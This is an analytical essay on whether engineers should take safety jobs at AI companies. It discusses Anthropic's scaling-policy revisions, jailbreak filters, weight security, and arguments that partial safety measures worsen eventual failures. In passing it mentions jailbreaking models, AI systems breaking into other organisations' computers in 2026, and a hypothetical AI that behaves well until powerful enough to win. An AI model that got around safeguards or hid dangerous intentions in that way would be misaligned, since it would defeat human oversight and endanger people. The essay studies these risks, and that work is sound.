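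Karnofsky is unsure whether the result justified the effort. A commenter on his post was more doubtful, estimating that someone could still jailbreak almost any model in about ten hours, a small part of the time needed to build a biological weapon. The commenter admitted to spending only about five hours thinking about the question. If the estimate is right, the filters may stop impulsive or unskilled people but hardly delay a determined group. They would still reduce the risk somewhat, but by less than the phrase "ASL-3 protections" suggests.

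The policy has a mixed record on security. It led Anthropic to hire more security staff, which Karnofsky thinks was good, and to concentrate on preventing the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Much of the effort went into limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems, so that a thief could not quickly copy such large files. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet but worries that Anthropic neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

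The staff also disagreed about the goal. Some thought that even a skilled employee with permission to use the weights should be unable to steal them, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard, which he thinks Anthropic probably met without the limits on outgoing data. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended the policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats its security had to withstand. It explained that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that theft by an employee would add little to it.

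The next level required protecting the weights against state-backed attackers, and Karnofsky saw no way to do that within about two years without pausing development or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Staff therefore did not feel the urgency they had felt about ASL-3. They were also under pressure to conclude that their models had not reached the next threshold, because admitting that they had would have hurt the company badly. He does not think their judgments were unreasonable, but he felt the pressure himself.

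He concludes that a goal works best when it is difficult but within reach, much as a runner does better aiming for a personal record than a world record. One early result fits this view. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It built an automated system and declared the goal met in October 2026, almost three months early. However, Anthropic both chose the goal and decided whether it had been met.

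### Danger without a trigger

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first. They thought dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously. Publishing a report in which the company admits to a high risk and then defends the release will not have the same effect.

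They came to a more favourable view after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. They preferred that it give up the promise openly and publish more about its models, including those that only its own staff use. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Even so, they thought it could have promised more without waiting for its rivals, such as a minimum number of safety staff, or board approval before releasing any model above a certain level of ability.

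Chris Painter of METR worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually and never reach a point that clearly called for action. A company might find each new model only slightly riskier than the last and have no particular reason to stop at any of them.

The history of one threshold supports both him and Karnofsky. Version 3 retained a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, and Anthropic has since redefined it twice, in April and July. Under the current wording, a model does not cross the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In autumn 2026 METR, which had examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified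 tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought that AI accounted for much of the increase. They did not find that Anthropic had crossed its threshold, which depends on a broader measure of progress and a different baseline. A company could approach such a threshold for a long time without anyone agreeing that it had reached it.

Karnofsky could fairly reply that the old thresholds gave no better warning, because the staff who had to raise the alarm knew the consequences of doing so. But that is a reason to let someone else decide when to raise it.

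### Who judges the participant

Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". Under version 3.4 of the company's policy, the chief executive and the employee in charge of the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. The policy requires an outside review only when a model can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and Anthropic has removed so much from the published report that outsiders can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic's leaders decide whether they have removed that much, though the Trust can ask for a review anyway.

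These people have a lot to lose by stopping. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, and its investors presumably expect it to keep releasing models.

Karnofsky agrees that outside review matters but says suitable reviewers are hard to find. Many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organizations and could become major donors to them, so even a non-profit might hesitate to criticize the company. Anthropic has since begun working with evaluators based inside the company. Mowshowitz welcomes this but doubts that these evaluators have as much access as ordinary employees, since AI companies want to protect their trade secrets. He thinks a company could mislead readers in a risk report if it wanted to.

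Better access would settle only part of the question. Evaluators inside Anthropic can check how its models behave and how well its safeguards work, but they cannot easily check whether its competitors are more careless. The argument for taking part depends on that premise, which also makes Anthropic look good. Karnofsky himself says that Anthropic finds it very hard to know what precautions its competitors take, or even what their unreleased models can do.

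The change of policy also damaged trust. The commenter who doubted the jailbreak filters recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the old policy as binding. They had also warned that security against state-backed attackers was unachievable, and that Anthropic would change the requirement before it had to meet it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding, but points out that it always allowed revisions and that this one took him about a year. An engineer who had joined because of the promise to pause would have found that her employer could withdraw it without her consent.

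### Safety jobs at AI companies

Critics argue that safety staff help a dangerous company succeed by making it look responsible, which attracts customers and recruits, and by solving problems that would otherwise delay its products. Anthropic, for example, wanted its policy to require certain safeguards before new models could launch. An employee who builds one of these safeguards therefore makes the model less dangerous but also helps the company release it.

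80,000 Hours advises people on careers with a large social benefit. In 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, asked it to stop advertising jobs at OpenAI. He objected to the company's conduct, including agreements that discouraged former employees from criticizing it, and did not trust it to make good use of safety staff. Conor Barnes, who ran the job board, replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety, but that advertising a job did not mean endorsing the employer. 80,000 Hours had already limited its OpenAI listings to safety and information security. Barnes thought people could do valuable work on an important problem even at an organization whose mission they disagreed with.

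Barnes's reply is reasonable about the engineer's own work, since a job at a bad company can still be useful. But it does not fully answer the complaint about reputation, because a company can advertise its safety team while ignoring the team's recommendations. An applicant cannot tell from the job title whether a company does this.

She can find out some of it before she accepts. She can ask former members of the team whether their work ever delayed a release, and whether the company gave them the computing power it had promised. She can also ask who would get the job if she declined, and read the contract. Anthropic now promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public, and to protect those who report breaches of its policy. If her work turns out to make no difference, she could leave and explain why.

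## The case that partial protection makes the eventual failure worse

Some people reject an assumption behind both the case for refusing and the case for taking part, that a dangerous project is better with some protection than with none. They accept that a serious failure is coming and think an early, small failure is better than a late, large one. They would advise the engineer to turn the job down because she would be good at it. Her work might keep the system from failing for several years while the company made it more powerful, and when it finally failed it would do far more damage.

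### The doomed rock climber

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) give the fullest version of the argument in *AI Safety*. They imagine watching a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk, which would improve her grip and take her higher but would not get her to the top. She would break a few bones if she fell now but die if she fell from much higher up. They conclude that giving her the chalk would be irresponsible.

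Their argument about AI has the same structure:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur. By a failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful one expects AI to be when it first fails, the worse one should expect the world to be.
3. One should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure with safety measures than without them.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

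If all four premises are true, people should not work on AI safety. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, and challenge anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to say which premise is false. Their argument requires only that later failures be worse on average. The climber might still land on spikes from a low height or on pillows from a great one. They do not object to safety work in general. Hospitals should keep sterilizing surgical instruments, for example, because the instruments do not become more dangerous over time.

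The third premise is about how powerful AI is when it first fails, so postponing that failure does harm only if AI keeps improving in the meantime. A commenter in the LessWrong thread on the paper objected that the example fits very poorly with the main safety measure people are arguing for, which is a pause or a halt. A halt is more like persuading the climber to stay on a ledge. The argument therefore applies to incremental mitigations that let development continue, such as filters, monitoring and most of what the engineer would do.

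### An example with four levels

The following example is this report's own. Suppose AI passes through four levels of power, and a failure at these levels does 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of damage. The chance of failure is the same at every level, and the first failure frightens everyone into stopping. If that chance is 50%, then

expected damage = (0.5 × 1) + (0.5² × 10) + (0.5³ × 100) + (0.5⁴ × 1,000) = 78

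The table compares this with two degrees of protection, and with a world in which people carry on after every failure.

| Chance of failure at each level | Chance of no failure at all | Expected damage if the first failure stops the climb | Expected damage if failures do not stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no protection) | 6% | 78 | 555.5 |
| 20% (weak protection) | 41% | 117 | 222.2 |
| 5% (strong protection) | 81% | 48 | 55.6 |

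If the first failure stops AI from advancing further, weak protection makes matters worse. It prevents many of the less harmful early failures that would have ended the danger, so AI reaches the fourth level more often, and the chance of a failure there rises from about 6% to about 10%. Strong protection still helps, but in this example it has to bring the chance of failure at each level below about 9% to be better than none.

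When failures do not stop the climb, even weak protection helps, because an early failure does not prevent a later one. In reality, each failure may have some chance of ending the climb, in which case weak protection does harm only when that chance is above about 78%. Whether weak protection does harm therefore depends largely on how reliably accidents make people give up a technology.

The first premise matters just as much. The table leaves some chance that the system never fails. If a system that reached the fourth level were certain to fail there, and the first failure stopped it from advancing further, expected damage would be about 141 with no protection, 527 with weak protection and 862 with strong protection. Any safety improvement short of perfect protection at the fourth level would then increase expected damage.

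### Optimism, holism and mitigation

Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies, which they call optimism, holism and mitigation. Optimists deny that failure is certain. They have to claim that safety will improve faster than danger grows. Claiming only that safety work will reduce the number of disasters isn't enough, since the argument is about the danger of a longer wait for the next disaster.

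Cappelen and colleagues doubt this. Every safeguard depends at some point on people or equipment that can fail, such as a regulator, a programmer or a switch that cuts the power, and they think there is a limit to how reliable these can become. Near-perfect safety also demands precision, which causing damage does not, and precision gets harder to achieve the closer one comes to it, just as a bullseye is more than ten times as hard to hit as the dartboard. They argue that even if AI helped with safety, and its power to protect kept pace on average with its power to harm, the balance would fluctuate. The power to harm would need to be ahead only once to cause a disaster, and because both powers would be growing, the disaster would be worse the later it came.

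These are good reasons to think that the chance of failure will never reach zero, but that does not make failure certain. A constant yearly chance would add up to near-certainty, like the risk from Häggström's repeated releases. If the chance instead starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never exceeds 2%. The dispute between the optimist and the pessimist therefore depends on whether the yearly chance keeps falling or levels off. Cappelen and colleagues argue that it will level off, but they have no measurements to show where. The engineer, who puts the total risk over twenty years at about 30%, does not accept their first premise. She still has to worry about the middle row of the table, where weak protection does harm even though failure is not certain.

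Holists accept that safety measures may make the first failure worse, but think people should look beyond it. One version of this reply is that a serious failure teaches more than a minor one, as a climber learns more from a broken ankle than from a bruise. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb. They add that institutions may learn too slowly to keep up with AI. They admit in a footnote that they have no decisive argument against the view that a large first failure would end climbing for good and a small one would not, though they call this view somewhat naive.

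Another version is that AI will first do enough good to outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues take no firm position on this but consider it a dangerous gamble, because an AI that could cure cancer might also be able to create a terrible virus.

The strongest holist reply is an example in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Obviously you should save it, even though the first attack will then kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000. By the same reasoning, if a catastrophe is coming whatever anyone does, people should prevent the smaller disasters that would come before it. This case belongs in the right-hand column of the table, where failures do not stop the climb.

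Cappelen and colleagues reply that the later attacks may not be certain, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. By a simple count of lives, letting the village burn would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of the attack on the town by more than about 6.7 percentage points, since 6.7% of 30,000 is about 2,000. If it also lowered the chance of the attack on the city by the same amount, a reduction of about half a point would be enough. They also suggest that an AI industry with a good safety record would attract more money, which might bring the final catastrophe sooner. They concede that the overall effect of safety measures in such a case is complicated, which is a considerable retreat from the climber example, where the answer was supposed to be clear.

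They use "mitigation" to mean limiting the damage once a failure has happened, like putting a net under the climber, whereas the incremental mitigations discussed earlier also include measures that make a failure less likely. They don't object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing an antiviral drug for a virus that an AI is about to release. But they doubt that mitigation can cope with the worst failures, because undoing harm is harder than causing it, just as cancelling the ripples in a pond is harder than throwing the stone that made them.

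They also think mitigation could backfire by making the timing of failures less predictable. In the example with four levels, if a failure always came at the second level, the damage would be 10. If it came half the time at the first level and half the time at the third, the average level would be the same, but the average damage would be 50.5. The arithmetic is correct, but they give no evidence that mitigation spreads failures out in this way.

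They make a more important concession at the end, which is that handles fixed to the rock would make the climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab to slow herself if she did. She might climb higher and still be better off. Many AI safeguards may resemble handles more than chalk. A barrier that keeps an AI system off the internet makes an accident less likely and limits the harm if one occurs. An engineer who took the argument seriously could therefore work on such barriers and avoid work that mainly makes a system reliable enough to sell.

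### Speeding up so that society adapts

The 2023 reply to Conjecture, *In favor of accelerating problems you’re trying to solve*, reaches a related conclusion by a different route. It recommends advancing AI in ways that expose people to its dangers while they are still manageable. It calls this differential acceleration, and measures success by how far society adapts in favour of AI safety. (It also accuses people who hold back of neglecting the security mindset.)

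The post illustrates the idea with a game. A heavy pendulum hangs in the middle of a room, with a blue button on one wall and a red button slightly lower on the opposite wall. The player wins $1,000,000 if the pendulum hits the blue button within ten minutes, but gets nothing if it hits the red one. The pendulum is too heavy to lift, so she has to swing it, which also sends it towards the red button. If she refuses, she may grow desperate as time runs out, push too hard and lose control.

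Because the red button is lower, a pendulum that swings equally far in both directions will hit red first. To win, the player must let it swing almost to the red button, then make up the difference in height with one last push. She can do this only because she can see the button. One reader objected that with AI, the red button is the level at which AI would permanently escape human control, and nobody knows where that is. The reader agreed that if people knew the level exactly, the best plan might be to release everything, learn from many small disasters and stop just before reaching it. But governments and companies would also have to stop together at short notice, and nothing suggests they could.

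The post's author replied that some strategy must be better than pushing straight at the blue button, and that people can choose what to accelerate. The author thought it very unlikely that Stable Diffusion, an AI image generator released in 2022, had noticeably raised the chance of AGI. Accelerating only technologies that don't lead toward the catastrophe reduces the risk, but exposure to an image generator may teach people little about an AI that resists control.

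The post's historical examples are not all accurate. It credits John von Neumann, a mathematician who worked on the first atomic bombs, with advocating mutually assured destruction, the policy of preventing nuclear war by ensuring that neither side could survive one. Von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a large nuclear arsenal. An obituary in *Life* quoted him as saying in 1950, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" He died in 1957, before the phrase "mutual assured destruction" came into use in the 1960s. His work on missiles did help to create the arsenals that deterrence later relied on, but he did not plan the stability that the post praises.

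As the post says, the US ban on alcohol enriched organized crime. This shows that holding back can do serious harm, but not that speeding up would have been better. The post also mentions that Yudkowsky's warnings about AI led people to found and fund AGI companies. If so, he accidentally advanced the field while trying to make it safe, which is the sort of mistake that made Conjecture ask for so much evidence.

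### What forest fires show

The post's best example is that fighting forest fires too aggressively raises the risk of extremely large ones. For much of the twentieth century, the US Forest Service tried to put out every fire quickly, and from 1935 it aimed to control each one by 10 a.m. the day after it was reported. In the dry pine forests of the American West, frequent small fires had previously cleared dead wood and young trees. Once crews began putting these fires out, the fuel built up, and later fires burned hotter and killed more of the large trees. Mild fires are also easier to put out, so the fires that escape control tend to burn in hot, dry, windy weather, much as the climber's chalk prevents only the short falls.

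The pattern does not hold everywhere. Some high, cold forests naturally burn severely but only once in a century or more, so decades of firefighting have changed them less. A warmer climate has also made large fires more likely, regardless of past firefighting.

Foresters now use prescribed burning, lighting small fires on purpose when the weather is mild. Later wildfires in western pine forests generally do less damage where crews have thinned the trees and burned the ground. But in 2022, two fires that Forest Service crews had set in New Mexico escaped, merged and burned more than 340,000 acres, more than any other fire in the state's recorded history. The service suspended prescribed burning for 90 days. Its chief said at the time that 99.84% of such fires went to plan, or all but about one in 600.

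How well this applies to AI depends on what corresponds to fuel. A small fire makes a forest safer by burning what a large fire would need, whereas an AI accident leaves AI as powerful as before. The closest equivalent is a capability overhang, which is ability that existing technology already permits but nobody has yet made use of, so it may appear suddenly. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, the philosophers Sterri and Skjelbred describe how one might arise. If a government banned companies from using advanced AI but not from researching it, investors could fund more powerful systems while they waited for the ban to end, and society would then meet those systems all at once. Gradual exposure might be safer in that case, although a ban that also covered research would avoid the problem.

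Foresters also know a great deal about how fire behaves, and they can wait for a damp day and bring hoses. Prescribed burning combines a small, deliberate fire with as much protection as the crew can provide, so it supports controlled exposure but not the advice to withhold chalk. The post makes a similar suggestion when it proposes giving AI tools to white hat hackers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission so that the owner can repair the weaknesses. This seems sensible, because the hackers choose the target in advance and somebody is ready to fix whatever they find.

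### Open release as a lesson

The post praises Stable Diffusion for exposing the public to AI in a much less controlled way. Because the developer, Stability AI, let anyone download the model, the public could not pressure it into withdrawing the technology and had to adapt. The post says artists accepted that AI was more capable than they had thought, and people began to take deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people) more seriously. It criticizes OpenAI for keeping control of its models and filtering what they produce, which may leave the public complacent.

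*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that openness helps by comparing deepfakes with self-driving cars. After one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, Uber suspended testing within nine days. Releases of generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, prompted no comparable self-restraint over deepfakes. According to the paper, this is because identifiable companies control the cars and have to worry about regulators and their reputation, while anonymous users make the deepfakes.

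The statistical evidence for this is not strong. The paper compared the six months before and after 17 events in the history of self-driving cars, including three fatal crashes. Measured risk fell after one federal policy and rose after another, and both changes could easily be chance. The paper suggests that companies respond to crashes so quickly that a six-month window includes both the shock and the reaction. This is plausible but hard to confirm from such data. The explanation does fit Stable Diffusion, where openness removed the one party that could have stopped.

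Society has adapted to some extent. In 2025, nearly three years after the release of Stable Diffusion, the United States made it a federal crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. The law addresses a harm people had already experienced, but it does little to prepare anyone for an AI system that nobody can switch off. The hope expressed in the post was that early exposure would prepare people for such a system.

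### Using accidents as warnings

The journal *Philosophy of AI* has published an exchange on whether accidents could bring about a ban on more powerful AI. In the paper that began it, *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argued that an accident is one of the more likely routes to such a ban. They imagine an AI system that could destroy a small city in 2030. A safety technology stops it, so nobody is alarmed and development continues. By 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, governments might have banned the research in time.

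They recommend "accident leveraging", which means working hard to turn an accident or near-accident into a ban. The accident would have to be large and clearly caused by AI, with no simple repair that made the problem seem solved. Even very large harms may not lead to a ban, since cars kill over a million people a year and governments still allow them.

Their view that only a large accident is likely to bring a ban weakens the rock climber argument. If small failures do not stop the climb, withholding protection so that they happen early achieves nothing. People would have to let through a failure big enough to frighten governments and be confident that it would not be too big.

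Sterri and Skjelbred understood the proposal as allowing accidents to happen, and doubted that anyone may expose people to serious harm for a distant goal that might never be achieved. They also thought the proposal might not work, because companies could describe a small accident as a technical glitch, and a very large one might come too late. There might be no warning at all, because a dangerous AI could behave well until it was powerful enough to win.

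The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh added that some risks build up without causing an accident that would reveal them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks held less and less cash in reserve, but a struggling bank's problems did not lead to stricter rules while it could still borrow from other banks. She thinks regulators should test whole systems for this kind of weakness instead of waiting for a failure. She also considers a regulator who keeps safety rules loose in the hope that an accident will persuade the public. That regulator uses the victims as a mere means. On some moral views, a regulator who loosened the rules only to help the economy might not be using the victims this way, but would have no plan for getting an accident of the right size.

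In their reply to the critics (2025), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne deny that they support causing accidents or allowing them in the sense that matters morally. They say that allowing an accident in this sense typically involves someone who is expected to help and knows that they could have prevented it. They want to put more effort into what happens after an accident.

This makes their proposal much easier to accept, but it also removes most of its force against safety work. Others expect the engineer to help, so the reply doesn't permit her to leave a known fault alone. The remaining claim is that prevention does hidden harm, and nobody can estimate that harm well enough to act on it. Suppose the city had 100,000 people. By a simple count of eight billion lives, letting it burn would be worthwhile if that raised humanity's chance of survival by more than 1 in 80,000. No one can tell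 whether an accident would change the odds by that much, or in which direction, so this reasoning needs a better foundation before it can justify the loss of a city.

Publicizing a prevented accident can also provide some of the warning without the harm. In the story of the city, the safety technology worked and nobody was alarmed, but the developer could have published what the system tried to do. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne themselves think that a near-accident might be enough to bring about a ban. An engineer who helps prevent an accident and insists that her employer report it helps both to avoid the harm and to spread the warning. People are also more likely to believe her because, as Sterri and Skjelbred point out, it is hard to use an accident in a campaign if you did nothing to prevent it.

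Sterri and Skjelbred would rather rely on anger over lost jobs. If AI replaced workers quickly in many countries at once, they argue, labour movements could demand a worldwide ban, and companies could not dismiss mass unemployment as a glitch. They accept that this might mean supporting faster automation for a while, which could also produce authoritarian governments. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that this kind of unrest has usually slowed the spread of machines without stopping it, as the Luddites found in the English textile industry. A ban in Europe alone might have no effect on the United States or China, and AI becomes harder to remove as an economy depends on it more.

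### The incidents of 2026

The 2026 incidents in which AI systems broke into other organizations' computers partly tested whether accidents work as warnings. The incidents attracted wide attention and were clearly linked to AI. The response, which included Anthropic's training delay, went beyond a few days of headlines, but it was mainly measures the companies had chosen and could reverse. Uber's reaction to the fatal crash in Tempe was similar, and by December 2018, nine months later, it was testing on public roads again.

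Some of the new measures may last. Anthropic may find its new waiting period for research use easier to keep than a long pause, because it is much less burdensome. But a short delay does not end the climb, and in the four-level example, weak protection does harm only if each failure has at least about a 78% chance of ending it.

A supporter of the third view can answer that these incidents were too small to count, since they came nowhere near the 10,000 deaths that Cappelen and colleagues require for a failure, and that a disaster on that scale might well bring a ban. But the argument was attractive because early failures were supposed to do little harm. If it takes thousands of deaths to bring a ban, the danger has already grown large enough for a failure to be catastrophic.

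## How unavoidable the hazard is and how much one participant changes

Whether an early disaster could bring a ban depends on whether anything could. People who call a hazard unavoidable may be making any of three claims:

- The hazard is eventual, meaning that somebody will create it at some time.
- The participant is replaceable, meaning that the hazard will arrive much the same without her. This is the unavoidability claim as defined earlier.
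- The hazard is unstoppable, meaning that no coordinated effort could prevent it.

One of these can be true without the others. If nine armfuls of wood are enough for the village bonfire and ten villagers each plan to bring one, every villager is replaceable, but the fire could still be stopped, because all ten could stay at home. Likewise, humanity might be certain to build a technology eventually, and one determined founder might still bring it forward by ten years.

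The case for taking part depends on the participant being replaceable, because even if a catastrophe is certain by 2060, that is no reason to help cause one in 2030. If the participant could campaign for a ban instead, she must also believe that a ban is unlikely or that her campaigning would do little to bring one about.

Someone who refuses on principle can accept all three claims, but someone who refuses in order to prevent the catastrophe must deny either that she is replaceable or that the hazard is unstoppable. The rock climber argument works only if failure is certain, but early failures do good mainly if they persuade people to stop. Its supporters therefore can't also hold that AI is unstoppable.

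The date of a hazard can matter even if the hazard will arrive eventually, but people often overlook this. One objection collected in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* is that slowing AI is futile because "you'll probably just die a few years later". But if each month of preparation lowers the total risk by 0.2 percentage points, as in the engineer's earlier example, a three-year delay lowers it by 7.2 points, about seven times what she expects to achieve by taking the job.

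### When one more developer lowers the risk

In an example that a reader gave Krueger, each developer has an 80% chance of succeeding, and the first to succeed decides the outcome, which has a 10% chance of being safe. Adding a third developer to two raises the chance of catastrophe from 86.4% to 89.3%. But the third developer is no more careful than the others, whereas a company that joins the race for the sake of safety expects to be. The example doesn't show how much more careful such a company must be to avoid raising the risk.

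With three developers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.2%. If all three are equally fast, the third is first in a third of those cases, or 33.1% of the time. This is made up of two kinds of case. In 3.2 points of the 33.1, neither rival would have succeeded, so the third developer creates a danger that would not have existed. In the other 29.9 points, it beats a rival that would have had only a 10% chance of being safe. The gain from beating rivals has to outweigh the new danger, so

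chance of safety needed = 10% + 90% × (3.2 ÷ 33.1) ≈ 19%

A third developer with more than a 19% chance of making its system safe lowers the total risk, even though its system would probably kill everyone if that developer won. The result changes a lot if the rivals are less likely to succeed.

| Each developer's chance of succeeding | Catastrophe with two developers | Catastrophe with a third that is no safer | Chance of safety the third needs to lower the total |
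|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86.4% | 89.3% | 19% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 78.8% | 49% |
| 20% | 32.4% | 43.9% | 81% |

In the bottom row, a developer with an 80% chance of being safe, compared with 10% for its rivals, would still make matters worse, because most of the times it won, nobody else would have built the system. A company can therefore judge its own care correctly and still be wrong to enter the race if it overestimates how likely its rivals are to succeed. This is an easy mistake, since companies have reason to exaggerate their progress to investors.

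The calculation assumes that each developer's success is independent of the others'. If success depends mainly on whether the technology is possible, the developers will tend to succeed or fail together. The third developer would then rarely be the only one to create the danger, and the standard it must meet falls towards 10%.

It also assumes that the third developer doesn't affect how fast or how carefully the others work. Suppose its arrival makes them hurry, so their chance of being safe falls from 10% to 8%. In the top row, the third developer then needs a 23% chance of safety instead of 19%.

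The assumption of equal speed matters most. A careful developer that always finished last would win only when both rivals had failed, so it could never replace a more dangerous winner. It would add to the risk unless it was certain to be safe. In this example a careful company has to be fast to do any good, although care usually takes time. The example leaves out the possibility that the company could do good without being fast by helping its rivals become safer, for instance by sharing its methods. Amodei makes a similar argument when he claims that a leading company can pull others towards better practices.

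### Whether a small push grows over time

A replaceable participant may still make the hazard arrive sooner. Conjecture argued that even small advances can make it arrive much sooner, because progress in AI is roughly exponential in its early stages. Its post included a graph of two exponential curves, in which the slightly higher one reached the level at which AI becomes lethal much earlier than the other.

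Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected in the comments that the push in the graph was not small. It equaled the progress the whole field would make in a third to a half of the time remaining. He added that compounding makes no difference to the date if progress is exponential. In that case, a participant brings the hazard forward by the time everyone else would have taken to make the same progress.

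This follows from the formula for exponential growth:

time until the dangerous level = doubling time × log₂(dangerous level ÷ present level)

Suppose ability doubles every year and has to increase 32-fold before it becomes dangerous, which takes five years. A discovery that raises ability by 10% shortens the wait by log₂(1.1) years, or about seven weeks. If somebody makes the same discovery three years later, it still shortens the wait by about seven weeks. The graph looks alarming because the gap in ability between the curves with and without the discovery keeps widening, but the curves stay about seven weeks apart in time.

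Conjecture replied that the graph was only meant to remind people that effects compound. It gave the example of a discovery that attracts $2 billion of investment, which at 20% growth a year becomes about $12.4 billion after ten years. Shah asked why the discovery should be worth the same amount now and later.

Both positions are partly right. Suppose total investment is $10 billion today and grows 20% a year. An extra $2 billion now equals a year's growth, so it would bring the hazard forward by about a year. Ten years later, the total would be about $62 billion, and an extra $2 billion would bring the hazard forward by only about two months. The same amount of money or work therefore speeds up a young field more than a mature one. But Shah's method already accounts for this, because others would have needed longer to supply that amount when the field was small.

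Another commenter suggested that early pushes might matter more if growth is faster than exponential, which could happen if AI systems did more of the research as they improved. In the simplest version, where the rate of growth is proportional to the current level, a 10% increase in ability cuts the remaining time by about 9%, or eleven months if ten years remain and about five weeks if one year remains.

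For the engineer, these quantities are very small. Suppose she would be one of 500 equally productive researchers and the company would need three months to replace her. Her refusal would delay the project by about four hours. At 0.2 percentage points a month, that delay would change the risk by roughly a thousandth of a percentage point. A researcher with an unusually important idea could make a much larger difference.

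### What comes back later

Paul Christiano, who helped to invent one of the main methods for training chatbots, argued in a comment on the same post that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring the final danger forward by less than a year, plausibly by only half a year. One reason is that progress also depends on building computers, training people, raising investment and developing products, which all take time. Another is capability overhang, since people who are slow to draw out what existing systems can do may catch up quickly later.

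He also thought that time close to the danger is worth more than time now, because people take the risk more seriously and researchers can study systems like the ones that will be dangerous. In his example, the world loses one year now, gets back half a year later, and values later years twice as much. The two effects cancel:

loss of 1 year now = gain of 0.5 × 2 later

If only a quarter of a year came back, later years would have to be four times as valuable, and if nothing came back, no value would be high enough.

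Christiano thought that faster AI progress had probably gone from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. He thought the overhang made faster progress less harmful than it seemed, but he did not conclude that people should speed AI up. Conjecture agreed that there had been such a turning point but put it a year earlier, at GPT-2, so the two sides were closer on this than the tone of the post suggests.

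The evidence for the half-year is thin. In the same thread, a researcher at AI Impacts described early, unpublished work on whether progress tends to slow after large advances in AI and other technologies. The data suggested that a large advance does not affect the later rate of growth, which would mean that a later slowdown offsets little or none of the advance. The researcher warned that the data set was small and the statistics were not rigorous.

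Conjecture also argued that using up an overhang requires discovering something new. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to write out its reasoning. According to Conjecture, a small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, knew about the technique for a few years before it spread, and their silence slowed progress considerably. Christiano thought instead that the technique became popular when models became good enough to benefit from it, and that any delay had almost no effect.

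Companies later trained models to reason at length in this way, which greatly improved their mathematics and programming. That supports Conjecture's view that a technique for drawing out existing abilities can lead to new ones, but it does not show how long the technique would have stayed unknown if its first users had said less about it.

Another commenter said that using up an overhang would clearly be good only if somebody else would almost certainly do it later, and if doing it early didn't attract investment or lead to further discoveries. The commenter imagined a button that does half of the remaining research at once, then stops all research for as long as that half would have taken. Pressing it would give people longer to study powerful systems without the research finishing any sooner. Real demonstrations of AI rarely work this way because they tend to attract money and talent.

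### The side effects of safety work

The engineer's main concern may be that safety work helps her company to build more capable systems. Christiano estimated the size of this effect by multiplying three numbers:

harm from side effects ÷ benefit of safety work = A × B × C

- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, which he put at 1% to 10%.
- B is how much they advance AI by accident, compared with how much they would advance it if they tried. He guessed 10%.
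- C is how much worse it is to speed up AI by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month. He guessed 10.

For example, suppose 1,000 of 10,000 AI researchers work on safety. One of them provides 0.1% of all safety research. She also accidentally advances AI capabilities a tenth as much as an ordinary researcher does, which is 0.001% of the total. Weighting this share ten times as heavily as her safety share gives 0.01%, a tenth of her contribution to safety. If A is 1% rather than 10%, the side effects offset only 1% of the benefit. Christiano thought that further corrections, such as the role of faster chips, brought his estimate close to 1%.

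If B is 10%, the engineer's reduction in total risk would fall from 1 point to 0.9, which gives her little reason to refuse. But B is very uncertain. Christiano said that many people concerned about safety seemed to put it near 100%, and that some put it at ten times the contribution of ordinary research when the safety work is good. At 100%, the side effects would cancel between a tenth and all of the benefit. At ten times, they would be at least as large as the benefit and perhaps ten times as large.

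Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method Christiano helped to invent, is the usual example of a high B. It trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make AI follow human wishes, but it also helped to turn language models into popular products. An engineer could therefore ask whether her own work would make the system easier to sell, since the average for all safety research may be a poor guide to her project. She should not avoid every project with side effects, though. Christiano pointed out that giving up 30% of possible topics loses more than 30% of the benefit, because researchers crowd into the topics that remain.

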